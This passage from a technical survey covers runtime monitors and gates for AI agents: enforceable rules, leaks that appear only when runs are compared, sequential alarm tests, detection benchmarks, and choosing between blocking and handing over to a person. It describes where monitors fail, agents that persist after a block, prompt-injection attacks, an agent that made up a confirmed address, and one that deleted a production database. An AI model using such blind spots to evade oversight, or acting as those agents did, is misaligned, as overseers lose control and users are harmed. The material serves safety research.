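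The method can fail when obligations overlap. If the assistant always starts a new payment before the previous confirmation arrives, at least one payment is unconfirmed at every step, even though every confirmation eventually arrives. A monitor that must preserve the order of actions can then never safely release them.

When runs always end, Ligatti and colleagues' monitor can enforce any rule about single runs, provided that a program can check the rule and that doing nothing satisfies it. In principle, the company could hold back all 500 of the assistant's actions, examine the finished run and release it only if it was acceptable. This would block every run that anyone could recognise as harmful or forbidden at the end, but a job that the company never releases still misses its goal.

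The assistant needs real results to continue. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then block the email. Some actions, such as accepting an offer that expires at noon, also have a different effect if delayed. A monitor also can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have.

Ray's gate has to decide on each action before it takes effect and can't hold it for later. He uses the rule about confirmations to show the limitation this creates. In one run, the assistant makes a payment and then confirms it. The rule permits this, so a transparent gate must let the payment through. In another run, the assistant makes the same payment but never confirms it. The two runs are identical up to the payment, so the gate lets it through here too, and the money is gone before the runs differ. Replacing the payment doesn't help,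 because a different action would spoil the run that would have followed the rule, and an equivalent payment would leave the problem unchanged.

A company's tools determine how much of the lost power it can recover. Tether can hold back file changes because the agent's command runs in a disposable layer. A bank interface that delays payments by an hour would let a monitor wait an hour for the confirmation. No such arrangement exists for an email that the assistant needs answered.

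It is often easier to change the rule. "Make no payment before the bookkeeper has confirmed it" is a safety property that serves much the same purpose, and a simple gate can enforce it. The company could have ordinary software send a notice automatically after each payment, since this takes no judgment. It could also refuse to accept the job as finished while any notice is missing. The assistant might then never finish, but somebody would know which notices were outstanding. The monitor for the video-processing agent only checks at the end of the run whether anything required is still missing, which is too late to prevent an irreversible action.

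A gate that only blocks actions can reduce the risk of a forbidden payment to zero, but it can't bound the risk that the whole run fails, because a run also fails if the work never gets done. An assistant that does nothing for 500 steps, for example, follows all the company's payment rules but pays no invoices.

### Leaks that appear only between runs

Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that arranges meetings. The user lets it tell other people when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting during a busy hour, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free hours are the same, but the user has a confidential interview during the busy hour, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are acceptable, since both slots are free. But if the interview changed the offer, someone who knows how the assistant usually picks slots can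 learn about the interview from the slot it offers.

The rule that forbids this compares runs. If two runs have the same task and the same shareable information, the assistant must disclose the same things in both. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduces the name *hyperproperty* for rules about sets of runs, and gives secure information flow and service level agreements as examples. The company's target that at most 1% of runs may fail is also a hyperproperty, because no single failure breaks it. A gate can still help meet the target, since preventing failures in individual runs lowers the share that fail.

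For the calendar leak, Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single runs detects nothing if it never raises a false alarm.

1. A violation consists of two runs that disclose different things.
2. A single run can't differ from itself, so every run, taken alone, keeps the rule.
3. A monitor that never raises an alarm about a run that keeps the rule can therefore never raise an alarm at all.

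The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so a better model doesn't help. But its definition of a false alarm is very broad. Suppose a monitor reads the assistant's reasoning and finds a note saying that the assistant chose slot 11 because of the interview. Most people would call an alarm justified, but under the definition it is false because this run alone broke no rule. The theorem therefore shows that an alarm from one run always depends on a guess about what the assistant would have done with a different calendar, not that monitors of single runs are useless against such leaks.

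Language-model agents add a further difficulty because they choose partly at random. Suppose one assistant tosses a coin to choose between slots 10 and 11, while another chooses based on whether the meeting is an interview. Either could offer slot 11, so a monitor that receives only the task, the free hours and the offer can't tell them apart from a single run. Comparing several runs can help. If an assistant offers slot 10 in all five runs with an ordinary meeting and slot 11 in all five with an interview, the chance of coin tosses producing this pattern is one in 1,024. This evidence is never conclusive, and a weaker influence would take many more runs to detect.

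Pandey and colleagues also had nine language models judge the calendar example, in ten variants with three repetitions each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 leaking runs and 1 of 30 runs without a leak. When shown both runs together, eight models reported the leak in all 30 cases, and Llama-4-Maverick reported it in 17. A judge that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30, so these figures don't show how well the models distinguish leaks from harmless differences. The pairs also differed only in the hidden reason, which made the leak easier to spot than it would be in ordinary use, where no two weeks of a calendar match so closely.

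An auditor can create matching pairs by running the same task twice with one detail changed. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 runs, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a leak because the software counted a word that appeared in only one version of the wording, even though the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

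To prevent such leaks while the assistant works, a company that accepts false alarms could block every message that the assistant writes after reading why the user is busy. This rule is a safety property, and Tether's label for the agent works on the same principle. But an assistant that reads the whole calendar before it answers could then arrange hardly any meetings. The company could instead run each task a second time with a different reason in the calendar and hold the message until it has compared the two results. That roughly doubles the cost, and random variation between the runs would still cause some false alarms. None of the six published guardrail designs that Pandey and colleagues examined makes such a comparison.

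The most dependable remedy is to give the process that writes the offer only the free and busy hours, so the reasons can't influence it. This leaves nothing to detect, so no monitor is needed. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what a monitor can detect. Pandey and colleagues note that the remedy requires an extra execution and loses whatever the hidden information would have contributed. For example, an assistant that can't see why an hour is busy can't suggest moving an unimportant meeting. In the office, one process could check invoices against the confidential price list while another, which never receives the list, writes to the suppliers. The second process could tell a supplier that the company disputes an invoice, but it couldn't say which price the company had expected.

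## Testing a whole run with step scores

A gate can enforce only written rules. To catch other failures, the company can have a model score how suspicious each step looks, but a run may fail even if no single score is high. For example, if the office assistant works from a mistaken note, each payment may look only slightly odd. Sequential testing, a branch of statistics, combines such scores into a verdict on the run before it ends.

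Raising an alarm at the first suspicious step would stop far too many good runs. If a check wrongly flags 5% of good steps and the steps are independent, it will flag at least one step in 99.4% of good 100-step runs, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 0.994. By the union bound, the company can stop at most 5% of good runs if it limits the false alarm rate at each step to 5% divided by the number of steps, or 0.05% for a 100-step run. But a stricter threshold also catches fewer bad steps. If the scores of good and bad steps follow bell curves with the same spread, and bad steps score two standard deviations higher on average, this change cuts the share of bad steps caught from about 64% to about 10%.

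| Length of run | False alarms allowed per good step | Bad steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5% | 64% |
| 100 steps | 0.05% | 10% |
| 500 steps | 0.01% | 4% |

A strict threshold also discards the information in scores below it. Ten moderately suspicious scores in a row are good evidence that something is wrong, but none of them triggers an alarm.

### A running total of evidence

A sequential test keeps a running total, M, instead of judging each score separately.

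1. M starts at 1.
2. At each step, the monitor works out two probabilities for the new score, given all earlier scores: f, its probability in a run that will fail, and g, its probability in a run that will succeed.
3. The monitor multiplies M by f/g, the *likelihood ratio*. M grows when the score is more typical of failing runs and shrinks when it is more typical of good ones.
4. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as M reaches 1/α, where α is the share of good runs the company is willing to stop.

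On good runs, the multiplier averages 1 at every step, whatever the earlier scores were. Each score occurs with probability g, so the average is the sum of g × f/g over all possible scores. That is the sum of f, and probabilities sum to 1. M therefore also averages 1 at every step. *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, then gives

P(M ever reaches 1/α in a good run) ≤ α.

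This follows from the earlier bound for barrier certificates, with an alarm in place of a failure, αM as the score and c = 0. The score starts at α and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most α. The bound holds for runs of any length. The steps don't have to be independent, because f and g account for the earlier scores.

For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Suppose a check marks each step as either "suspicious" or "fine", and that it marks a third of the steps suspicious in good runs and two thirds in failing runs. Each suspicious mark then doubles M, and each fine one halves it. M starts at 1, so the alarm goes off when suspicious marks outnumber fine ones by five, which brings M to 32. That happens in only 1 in 32 good runs (3.1%), even if they go on forever, while a failing run reaches the threshold after 15 steps on average. The same check would be useless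 as an alarm on single steps, because it marks a third of the steps in good runs suspicious.

This example assumes that a failing run looks bad from the start. If the run goes wrong only at step 300, M will have shrunk by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰ and will need about 315 more steps to reach the threshold, so a 500-step run would end first. To catch late failures, the company can keep 500 totals, one starting at each step with a value of 1/500. Their sum still averages 1 on good runs, so an alarm at 20 still has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The total that starts at step 300 has to grow 10,000-fold, which takes about 42 steps, nearly three times as long as if the company had known when the failure would begin.

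### When the ratios are only estimates

Nobody knows f and g for a real agent, so *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) estimates M from labelled runs. For each step number, it trains a simple classifier to predict from the scores so far whether the run will fail. M is the predicted odds of failure divided by the overall odds of failure. The classifier learns from real failing runs, including those that start well, so a good start need not lower M as much as it does in the example.

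An estimated M may not average 1 on successful runs, and if it doesn't, Ville's threshold guarantees nothing. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on whole runs. They record the highest M in each successful run and set the threshold so that, with high confidence, at most a share α of future successful runs will exceed it. For an α of 5% and 95% confidence, this takes at least 59 successful runs. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, including in length. A threshold calibrated on 100-step runs is not valid for 500-step runs, which have more chances to cross it.

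The experiments covered six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions, where a run fails if the final answer is wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of information, Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the agent's chance of success after each tool call. With permission to stop up to 40% of good runs, the methods did as follows:

| Method | Good runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
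|---|---|---|
| Raw score, alarm below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold calibrated on whole runs | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated M, a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated M, threshold calibrated on whole runs | 31% | 78% |

The last method caught the most failing runs of any method that kept to the limit. But the calibrated raw score stopped far fewer good runs than the limit allowed, perhaps because a model that answers in round numbers leaves few thresholds to choose from. Part of the calibrated raw score's lower detection rate comes from this stricter setting. A 40% limit is also far too loose for an office assistant, since the company would not accept interruptions in two out of five good jobs.

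Accurate probabilities alone do not limit false alarms, as another example from Sadhuka and colleagues shows. Suppose 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success, the rest have a 50% chance, and the monitor reports both figures correctly. Stopping every run with a chance of 1% or less then ends about half of the runs that would have succeeded. The monitor reports how likely a run with a given score is to succeed, but the false-alarm rate depends on how likely a successful run is to get a low score.

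In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when the latest score falls below a fixed threshold. As with E-valuator, they calibrated this threshold on whole runs. On mathematics problems, the strictly calibrated version of the simple monitor caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator. E-valuator caught more harmful outputs in one set of conversations, and the simple monitor caught more in another. The version of E-valuator that used Ville's threshold with estimated ratios exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% for Mistral-7B, one of the two models that wrote the solutions.

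The simple monitor also raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution on the mathematics problems. Sadhuka and colleagues had found E-valuator faster on the same kind of problem. It stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. The two teams used different models and scores, and they measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged only over the failing runs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the hard cases can look fast.

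The running total may add little when each score already reflects the whole history, as the scores in both experiments could. The quality of the score seems to matter more. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a specially trained scoring model with the solving model's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at similar false-alarm rates.

### Treating the run as failing

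All these guarantees limit false alarms on good runs but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies them. If failing runs produce the same scores as good ones, every multiplier is 1 and M never changes.

To limit missed failures, the company has to swap the two hypotheses, as Sadhuka and colleagues note in a footnote. The test then assumes that the run is failing, and the agent may not do anything risky until the scores refute that assumption. The monitor multiplies by g/f instead of f/g, so the total averages 1 on failing runs, and at most 5% of them ever reach 20. Until a run reaches 20, the assistant could read messages and prepare drafts but not make payments.

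This is hard because many failing runs start well. If a share w of failing runs look exactly like good runs up to the present step, any sequence of scores is at least w times as likely in failing runs as in good ones, so the total cannot exceed 1/w. If w is 10%, the total cannot exceed 10, so no run can reach 20. In the 95 failed runs described earlier, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. If runs look normal until their fault, about half of the failing 500-step runs still look good at step 90, and the total cannot exceed 2. The company could clear runs sooner by assuming that failing runs look bad from the start, but the 5% limit would no longer hold.

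Calibrating a threshold avoids estimating f and g, but it still requires labelled failing runs. Schirmer and colleagues choose the least sensitive threshold that still catches enough of them, much as Ray calibrates a gate on whole runs. Limiting misses to 5% takes at least 19 failing runs if the guarantee only has to hold on average over calibrations, and at least 59 if it has to hold with 95% confidence for the monitor the company deploys. If 2% of jobs fail, collecting 59 failures takes about 3,000 jobs. Both guarantees also require future failures to resemble the labelled ones.

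In tests on mathematics problems, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but low limits caused many false alarms. The resulting bound is still useful because at most 5% of all runs fail without an alarm, and fewer if failures are rare. But a failing run counts as caught even if the alarm comes at the last step, so the bound doesn't limit the harm done before the alarm.

### Judging a run and finding the bad step

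Recent benchmarks suggest that models are much better at recognising a bad run than at finding where it went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 agent runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent and any danger comes from its own mistakes. In one run, a lookup of a hotel's address fails, and the agent makes up an address and reports it as confirmed. Most of the unsafe runs are synthetic. A model inserted one to three faults into safe runs, and the team kept only the runs that all three annotators accepted.

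The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct.

| Task | Trained people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a complete run is unsafe | 91 | 80 |
| Find the risky steps to within three steps | 90 | 59 |
| Also name which of five kinds of fault each one is | 82 | 46 |
| Find the steps and name which of twelve kinds each one is | 73 | 36 |

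The second task is easier than it looks because the tolerance of three steps on either side creates a seven-step window, which covers more than a quarter of an average run. People did almost as well at finding the steps as at judging the run, so unclear labels alone don't explain the model's much lower score. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results may have improved.

Monitors that work during a run also lack evidence from later steps. When the researchers cut each unsafe run after its first risky action, the best F1 score for telling safe from unsafe runs was 64. The models tended to call these partial runs safe. They only judged recordings, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an alarm would have prevented anything. Keeping only unanimous cases probably made the task easier than judging real runs.

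*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for the advantage of whole runs. A monitor that summarises the run as it goes has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. For instance, the bookkeeper's message about the March invoices looks unimportant until the assistant starts paying them again. The paper's method compresses the entire run into 16 learned vectors after it ends, then gives a second model both the vectors and the original text.

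With the open model Qwen3-8B, this approach judged 91.6% of runs correctly on ASSEBench, a benchmark of agent safety, compared with 83.1% for a method that updates its memory at every step. On a separate test of long texts, its safety score fell only from about 79% to 76% as the context grew to more than 8,000 words, while the step-by-step method's score fell from about 78% to 55%. This supports keeping the original history available. However, the approach needs the complete run, so it can help an auditor but cannot stop the agent in time.

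A system with a similar name, *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), does score partial runs. It uses a monitor trained on the internal activity of a language model that reads the agent's run. The training data had only one label per run, so people didn't have to label every step. On ATBench, a benchmark of agents that use tools, one version caught 91.9% of unsafe runs by the end but only 41.4% before the run was complete. GPT-5.2 caught 54.5% before the end, but its verdicts on complete runs were right only 51.5% of the time, so its higher figure is little evidence that it can recognize unsafe runs early. An alarm before the last step may also come after the harm has happened.

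### Alarms at the wrong moment

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measured how close alarms come to the first bad step. Their main test used 216 runs of coding agents, half of which contained a violation, such as stealing data or installing a hidden way back into the system. Models wrote the runs from patterns of documented incidents, and each monitor received one step at a time. An alarm counted as early if it came at the first bad step or up to three steps later.

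| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early alarms, as a share of bad runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| 23 categories of forbidden behaviour | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |
| Text patterns first, GPT-4.1-mini for unclear cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini at every step | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |

The text patterns flagged most bad runs, but on average five steps before anything bad happened. Picking a step at random would have produced early alarms in 24% of cases. So a high detection rate can consist largely of false alarms that happen to fall in bad runs. Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors in general are unsuited to real-time oversight, but they tested only one set of patterns, which is too little to support that conclusion. A gate that checks payees against an approved list also uses a simple rule, yet it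 blocks a forbidden payment at exactly the right step.

GPT-4.1-mini did well on all three measures, but the runs averaged only 13 steps. It flagged 5.6% of the clean runs. If its false alarms were independent and equally likely at every step, it would flag about 36% of clean 100-step runs and 90% of clean 500-step runs. Even in the short runs, if 8.1% were bad, as in the larger collection from the same project, only 60% of its alarms would be correct. The generated runs were also tidier than real logs.

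*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests more strictly whether a monitor stops the agent at the right moment. It contains 1,139 generated runs that each lead to a hazard, and marks both the first sign of danger and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor should stop the agent between the two. In one run, the first sign is a warning that some files are critical, and the point of no return is a command to delete them without confirmation.

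GPT-4o, the best of 16 models, stopped in this window and named the right type of risk in 40.7% of runs. It stopped too early in 31.1% and too late in 0.7%. On average, the 16 models stopped too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it also marked the windows, although a second model and human reviewers checked its labels. Since every run contains a hazard, the benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor would stop a safe run.

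Sun and colleagues replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro then went from stopping too early to stopping in the window in 115 runs, compared with 27 for the open model QwQ-32B. The researchers take this as evidence that Gemini follows the developing situation better. The change also implies that alarming words had triggered at least some of Gemini's early stops.

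The early stops seem to contradict *HINTBench*, where models too often called partial runs safe. The results probably differ because *HINTBench* asks for one verdict on each partial run, whereas *PASTABench* asks at every turn and ends the run at the first alarm. A monitor with a modest chance of a false alarm at each turn will therefore often stop the run before the danger begins, as the check that fires on 5% of good steps would.

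Training on the moment of failure can reduce both kinds of error. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, collected about 2,300 runs in which groups of agents worked on mathematics, programming or research tasks. In the failed runs, they marked the earliest step whose correction could have saved the task. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of partial runs that differ by one step, one ending just before the error and the other just after it. A second training stage rewarded the model for naming the right step and agent.

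On runs held back from training, the small model raised an alarm in 2.4% of the good ones, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the larger models tested. Its F1 score for finding the exact step was 66, compared with 47. On a benchmark from another team, it found the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1, the next best.

Part of the advantage on the held-back runs probably comes from training on the same kind of data, which the larger models lacked. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also removed successful runs with visible mistakes, even if the agents later recovered. A real assistant makes such mistakes, so its successful runs would probably cause more false alarms. The labels mark task failure, not harm, so the test doesn't show whether the model would detect a leak in a run that achieves its goal. Despite the paper's title, the method is trained to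 detect an error that has just happened, not to predict one.

### Delay and irreversible harm

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how much harm it can still prevent. Suppose an alarm comes 15 steps after the failure begins, the average delay in the example with suspicious and fine marks. If the assistant's misreading of the bookkeeper's message makes each of the remaining 491 steps equally harmful, stopping after 15 of them prevents 97% of the damage. In the example of the leaked price list, the harm is complete after three steps. The alarm comes 12 steps later, too late to prevent the leak, though it can still help the company limit the consequences.

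In that example, the test would not have raised an alarm by the time of the leak, because three suspicious marks raise M only from 1 to 8, well short of the threshold of 20. A score that is 20 times as likely in failing runs as in good ones could push M over the threshold in one step. But a gate could also use a score that distinctive to block the action before it takes effect. Running totals are therefore better suited to failures that develop slowly, such as repeated small overpayments.

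Most published measures of delay don't account for this difference. Schirmer and colleagues report how much of the output had appeared before the alarm, and Li and colleagues report whether the alarm came before the run ended. In *StepShield*, an alarm three steps after a deletion still counts as early. Only *PASTABench* marks the point at which harm becomes irreversible.

Felicia and colleagues begin their paper with a case from July 2025, in which an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during what should have been a routine task. Its earlier actions had seemed harmless. If their scores had also been normal, a running total would have had no evidence to add up before the deletion, and only a check that stopped the command itself would have helped.

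## Choosing when to block, hand over or stop

When a check fires, the system can block the action, replace it, roll back earlier actions, hand control to somebody else or end the run. Each response leaves the agent and the outside world in a different state and is safe only if that state has certain properties.

| Response | State afterwards | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The world is unchanged, and the agent's history contains a refusal | Doing nothing is safe, and the agent proposes something better next |
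| Replace | The world contains an action that the agent did not choose | A safe substitute exists, and the agent's later steps still fit it |
| Roll back | Files or accounts are as they were earlier | The system saved the earlier state, and nobody outside has acted on the changes since |
| Hand over | The same state, with a different decision-maker | The expert can still repair the situation, understands it and arrives in time |
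| End the run | The job is partly done | A partly finished job does no harm |

Even blocking can do damage. Suppose the office assistant is moving the invoice archive and has deleted an old file but not yet written the new one. If the gate blocks the write or ends the run, the invoices are lost.

In Ray's theory of enforceable rules, a block is an action with no outside effect. This definition is enough to decide whether a run breaks a payment rule, but as Ray notes, it leaves out delays, retries and changes to the agent's memory, all of which affect what the agent does next.

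### How a block changes the run

Ray proves with a two-step example that tests on unmonitored runs can miss this effect completely. Imagine two agents, one compliant and one persistent. Without a gate, each agent's first proposal is a violation in 10% of runs, and its second is always harmless. The check gives every proposal the same score, so its accuracy is also the same for both agents. They differ only after a block. The compliant agent then proposes something harmless, while the persistent agent proposes a new violation half the time. (The argument works for any probabilities between 0 and 1.)

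Suppose a gate blocks the first proposal and allows the second.

| Agent | Runs that fail without the gate | Runs that fail with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 10% | 0% |
| Persistent | 10% | 50% |

The same gate removes all the risk from the compliant agent but makes the persistent agent five times as dangerous. To make the persistent agent safe, the gate would have to block both steps. It would then stop an average of 1.4 acceptable actions per run, compared with 0.9 for the compliant agent.

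A company therefore can't use accuracy measured on unmonitored runs to predict how often the agent will fail once the gate is on, or how much acceptable work the gate must block to reach a target. More unmonitored runs don't help, because none of them contains a reaction to a block. The office assistant might react to a refused payment by asking the bookkeeper, splitting the payment into smaller ones or trying another tool, and the company has to run it with the gate on to find out.

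### Weighing a block against what follows

If the company knows how the agent reacts, it can take the reaction into account. In Ray's rule, p is the chance that the proposed action is a violation, λ is the weight given to the harm of a violation, and w is the cost of blocking an acceptable action. Γ is the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the action. The gate should block if

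λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

The left side is the expected harm that the block avoids, minus the expected loss from a wrong block. With λ = 10 and w = 1, the rule becomes 11p − 1 ≥ Γ. If the future is equally good whether or not the gate blocks, Γ is 0 and the gate should block when p is at least 1/11, or about 9%. Other values of Γ can change this threshold a lot.

| What happens after a block | Γ | Block if the chance of a violation is at least |
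|---|---|---|
| The same as after allowing the action | 0 | 9% |
| In 20% of cases, the assistant finds another way to commit a violation | 2 | 27% |
| The bookkeeper looks in and prevents some later mistakes | −0.5 | 4.5% |
| The bookkeeper prevents twice as much later harm | −1 | 0%, so always block |
| The invoices are lost, which is as bad as a violation | 10 | 100% |

In the second row, the gate would allow an action with a 20% chance of being a violation because blocking it costs more. Allowing it costs 10 × 0.2 = 2 on average, while blocking costs 0.8 for the possible mistake plus 2 for what follows. This is mainly a reason to look for a better response. Ray's model offers only blocking and allowing, but the same calculation works for handing over or stopping. If ending the run and calling the bookkeeper costs 1.5 in total, that is the best choice here.

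In the model, a company that has set a limit on run-level failure can raise λ until the resulting gate meets that limit, so λ need not be a judgement about how bad a violation is.

A second example from Ray shows that a gate's decision should depend on what it has already blocked. The first proposal gets a high score in 40% of runs, and 80% of those proposals are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20% of them are violations. The run ends if the gate allows the proposal; otherwise, the agent tries again. The new proposal always gets a low score, but 60% of new proposals are violations when the blocked one scored high, compared with 2% when it scored low.

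Ray calculated the lowest number of acceptable proposals that a gate has to block per run to keep the risk of failure at 5%.

| What the gate uses | Acceptable proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|
| One fixed threshold on the score | 1.14 |
| The score and the step number | 0.86 |
| The score and everything that happened earlier | 0.55 |

The best gate always blocks a high-scoring proposal and the retry after it. It also blocks a low-scoring first proposal in about 65% of runs, but lets the retry through. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a simple memory of earlier blocks, bringing in the user after three in a row.

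These gains depend on knowing how the agent reacts, and Ray specified the reactions in this example. For a real assistant, a company would have to estimate Γ by running the same jobs several times in a sandbox, blocking a given action in some runs and allowing it in others.

### The same tasks with and without a gate

Ray ran part of such a comparison on the AgentDojo benchmark. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, worked on tasks in which tool results contained planted instructions to do something harmful. Each condition had 949 runs. The gate was a second model that scored every proposed tool call and dropped those with scores above a threshold.

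| Gate | Calls blocked | Runs with a successful attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, strict threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The strict gate cut successful attacks by 91% and completed tasks by 29%, so it did more than stop the agent from working. But much of its blocking prevented no successful attacks. In the 560 runs set in a simulated workplace, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate reduced successful attacks by less, and that reduction could be due to chance.

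Gemma-2-9B, which Ray used as the reference judge in tests on single instructions, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds. At the strictest threshold, it blocked 35% of the calls in the banking tasks, and attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144 runs.

Ray then repeated the 389 runs from the three task groups in which attacks could succeed, and compared each run with its counterpart. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so it may have changed which attacks succeeded more than it reduced how many did.

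Ray takes the attacks that occurred only with a gate as direct evidence that blocking redirected the agent. Redirection probably explains some of them, but chance also plays a part. Without a gate, the agent suffered 45 successful attacks in its first run of these 389 tasks and 38 in its second, although no one had deliberately changed anything. Isolating the effect of blocking would also require comparing pairs of runs without a gate. The contrast between 34 and 5 is still strong evidence that the strict gate prevents many more attacks than it causes.

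### When to call a person

Handing over control avoids the problem of a persistent agent, because another person or model chooses the next action. Robotics researchers have studied when robots that learn from a human supervisor should hand over control. The person's corrections can also serve as training data, though a handover is useful even if the agent learns nothing from it. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) collects short takeovers by a stronger model as training data.

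Each handover costs the person time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure this burden as

L × (number of switches) + (number of actions the person takes),

where L is how long one switch takes, counted in actions. A switch is slow if the person has to leave other work and understand what the robot is doing. Suppose L is 5. Ten takeovers of two actions each require 20 switches and cost 120 units of time. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 40, although the person performs the same number of actions.

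An earlier method, SafeDAgger, predicts how much the robot's action would differ from the person's. It calls the person when the predicted difference rises above a threshold and returns control to the robot as soon as it falls below. Near the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. To reduce this switching, LazyDAgger returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. While the person is in control, it measures the difference by comparing the person's action with the robot's proposed one, instead of predicting it.

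Hoque and colleagues tested both rules on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The robot had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn further during the test.

| Rule | Successes in 10 trials | Switches in all | Actions by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | none | none |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

The person did slightly more work under LazyDAgger but was interrupted far less often, so the total burden was lower whenever a switch took longer than about 0.3 actions. SafeDAgger often returned control before the difficult part was over, and five of its trials ran out of steps. Both of LazyDAgger's failures came from not calling the person when the robot needed help, which a better rule for returning control would not prevent.

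*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore changed the rule for calling the person. The robot asks for help if its situation is new or if it is likely to fail. To measure novelty, the method trains several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the demonstrations and calculates how much the copies' actions differ. To measure risk, it trains a separate network to estimate the chance that the robot will complete the task by itself. The risk estimate matters in familiar but difficult situations, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

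The supervisor sets a budget, for example requests at 1% of steps. The system then sets each threshold so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so the total was close to twice the budget. More importantly, the budget limits how often the robot asks for help, not how often it fails. If 5% of states are dangerous and the robot asks for help in only 1% of all states, it must handle most of the dangerous ones without help.

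After training, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help and in all 20 attempts with help. With help, a version without the novelty measure succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, and one without the risk measure succeeded in 18 of 20. Each version had also been trained under its own rule, so the figures don't isolate the effect of asking at the right moment. On a physical robot that routed a cable around pegs, success rose from 12 of 15 attempts without help to 15 of 15 with it, and the person stepped in an average of 0.4 times per attempt.

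Both measures are harder to apply to the office assistant. Its full history is new at almost every step, so novelty would have to be measured on a simpler description of the situation. Like the voters discussed earlier, copies of its model would agree with each other if they all read the same mistaken note.

### Acting before the expert can no longer help

Even if the agent is likely to fail, the person may not have to step in yet. Suppose the assistant has addressed a confidential message to the wrong supplier and will not notice the mistake. It is unlikely to succeed on its own, but the bookkeeper can correct the address at any time before the assistant sends the message.

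Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, derive a rule for intervening at this moment, in which the expert takes over only if the agent's proposed action would raise the expert's cost-to-go by more than a set amount, ℓ. Writing the draft hardly changes what the bookkeeper could still achieve, but sending it does.

By the earlier recoverability proof, the extra cost of the shared run is the sum of the amounts by which each action raises the expert's cost-to-go. Under this rule, the expert replaces every action that would raise it by more than ℓ, so the total over T steps is at most ℓT. To keep this bound on added failure risk to one percentage point over 500 steps, ℓ can be at most 0.002 percentage points.

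To apply the rule exactly, somebody has to know at every step what the expert would do and how much worse the agent's action is. This takes more attention than answering an occasional request for help. In practice, a model would have to estimate the loss, and the bound would then depend on how accurate that estimate is. Liu and colleagues also show that an agent trained on these corrections can avoid compounding errors if large losses are rare enough.

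### A controller that corrects the action

Sometimes there is no time to call a person for help. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a recovery controller for a robot arm. The controller detects trouble 0.4 seconds ahead on average.

1. At every step, the system scores whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training data and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp the object. A small network combines the three scores, with weights that depend on the stage of the task.
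2. A second network, Q, predicts the lowest combined score in the rest of the run if the robot takes its proposed action.
3. If Q is at least 0, the robot takes the action.
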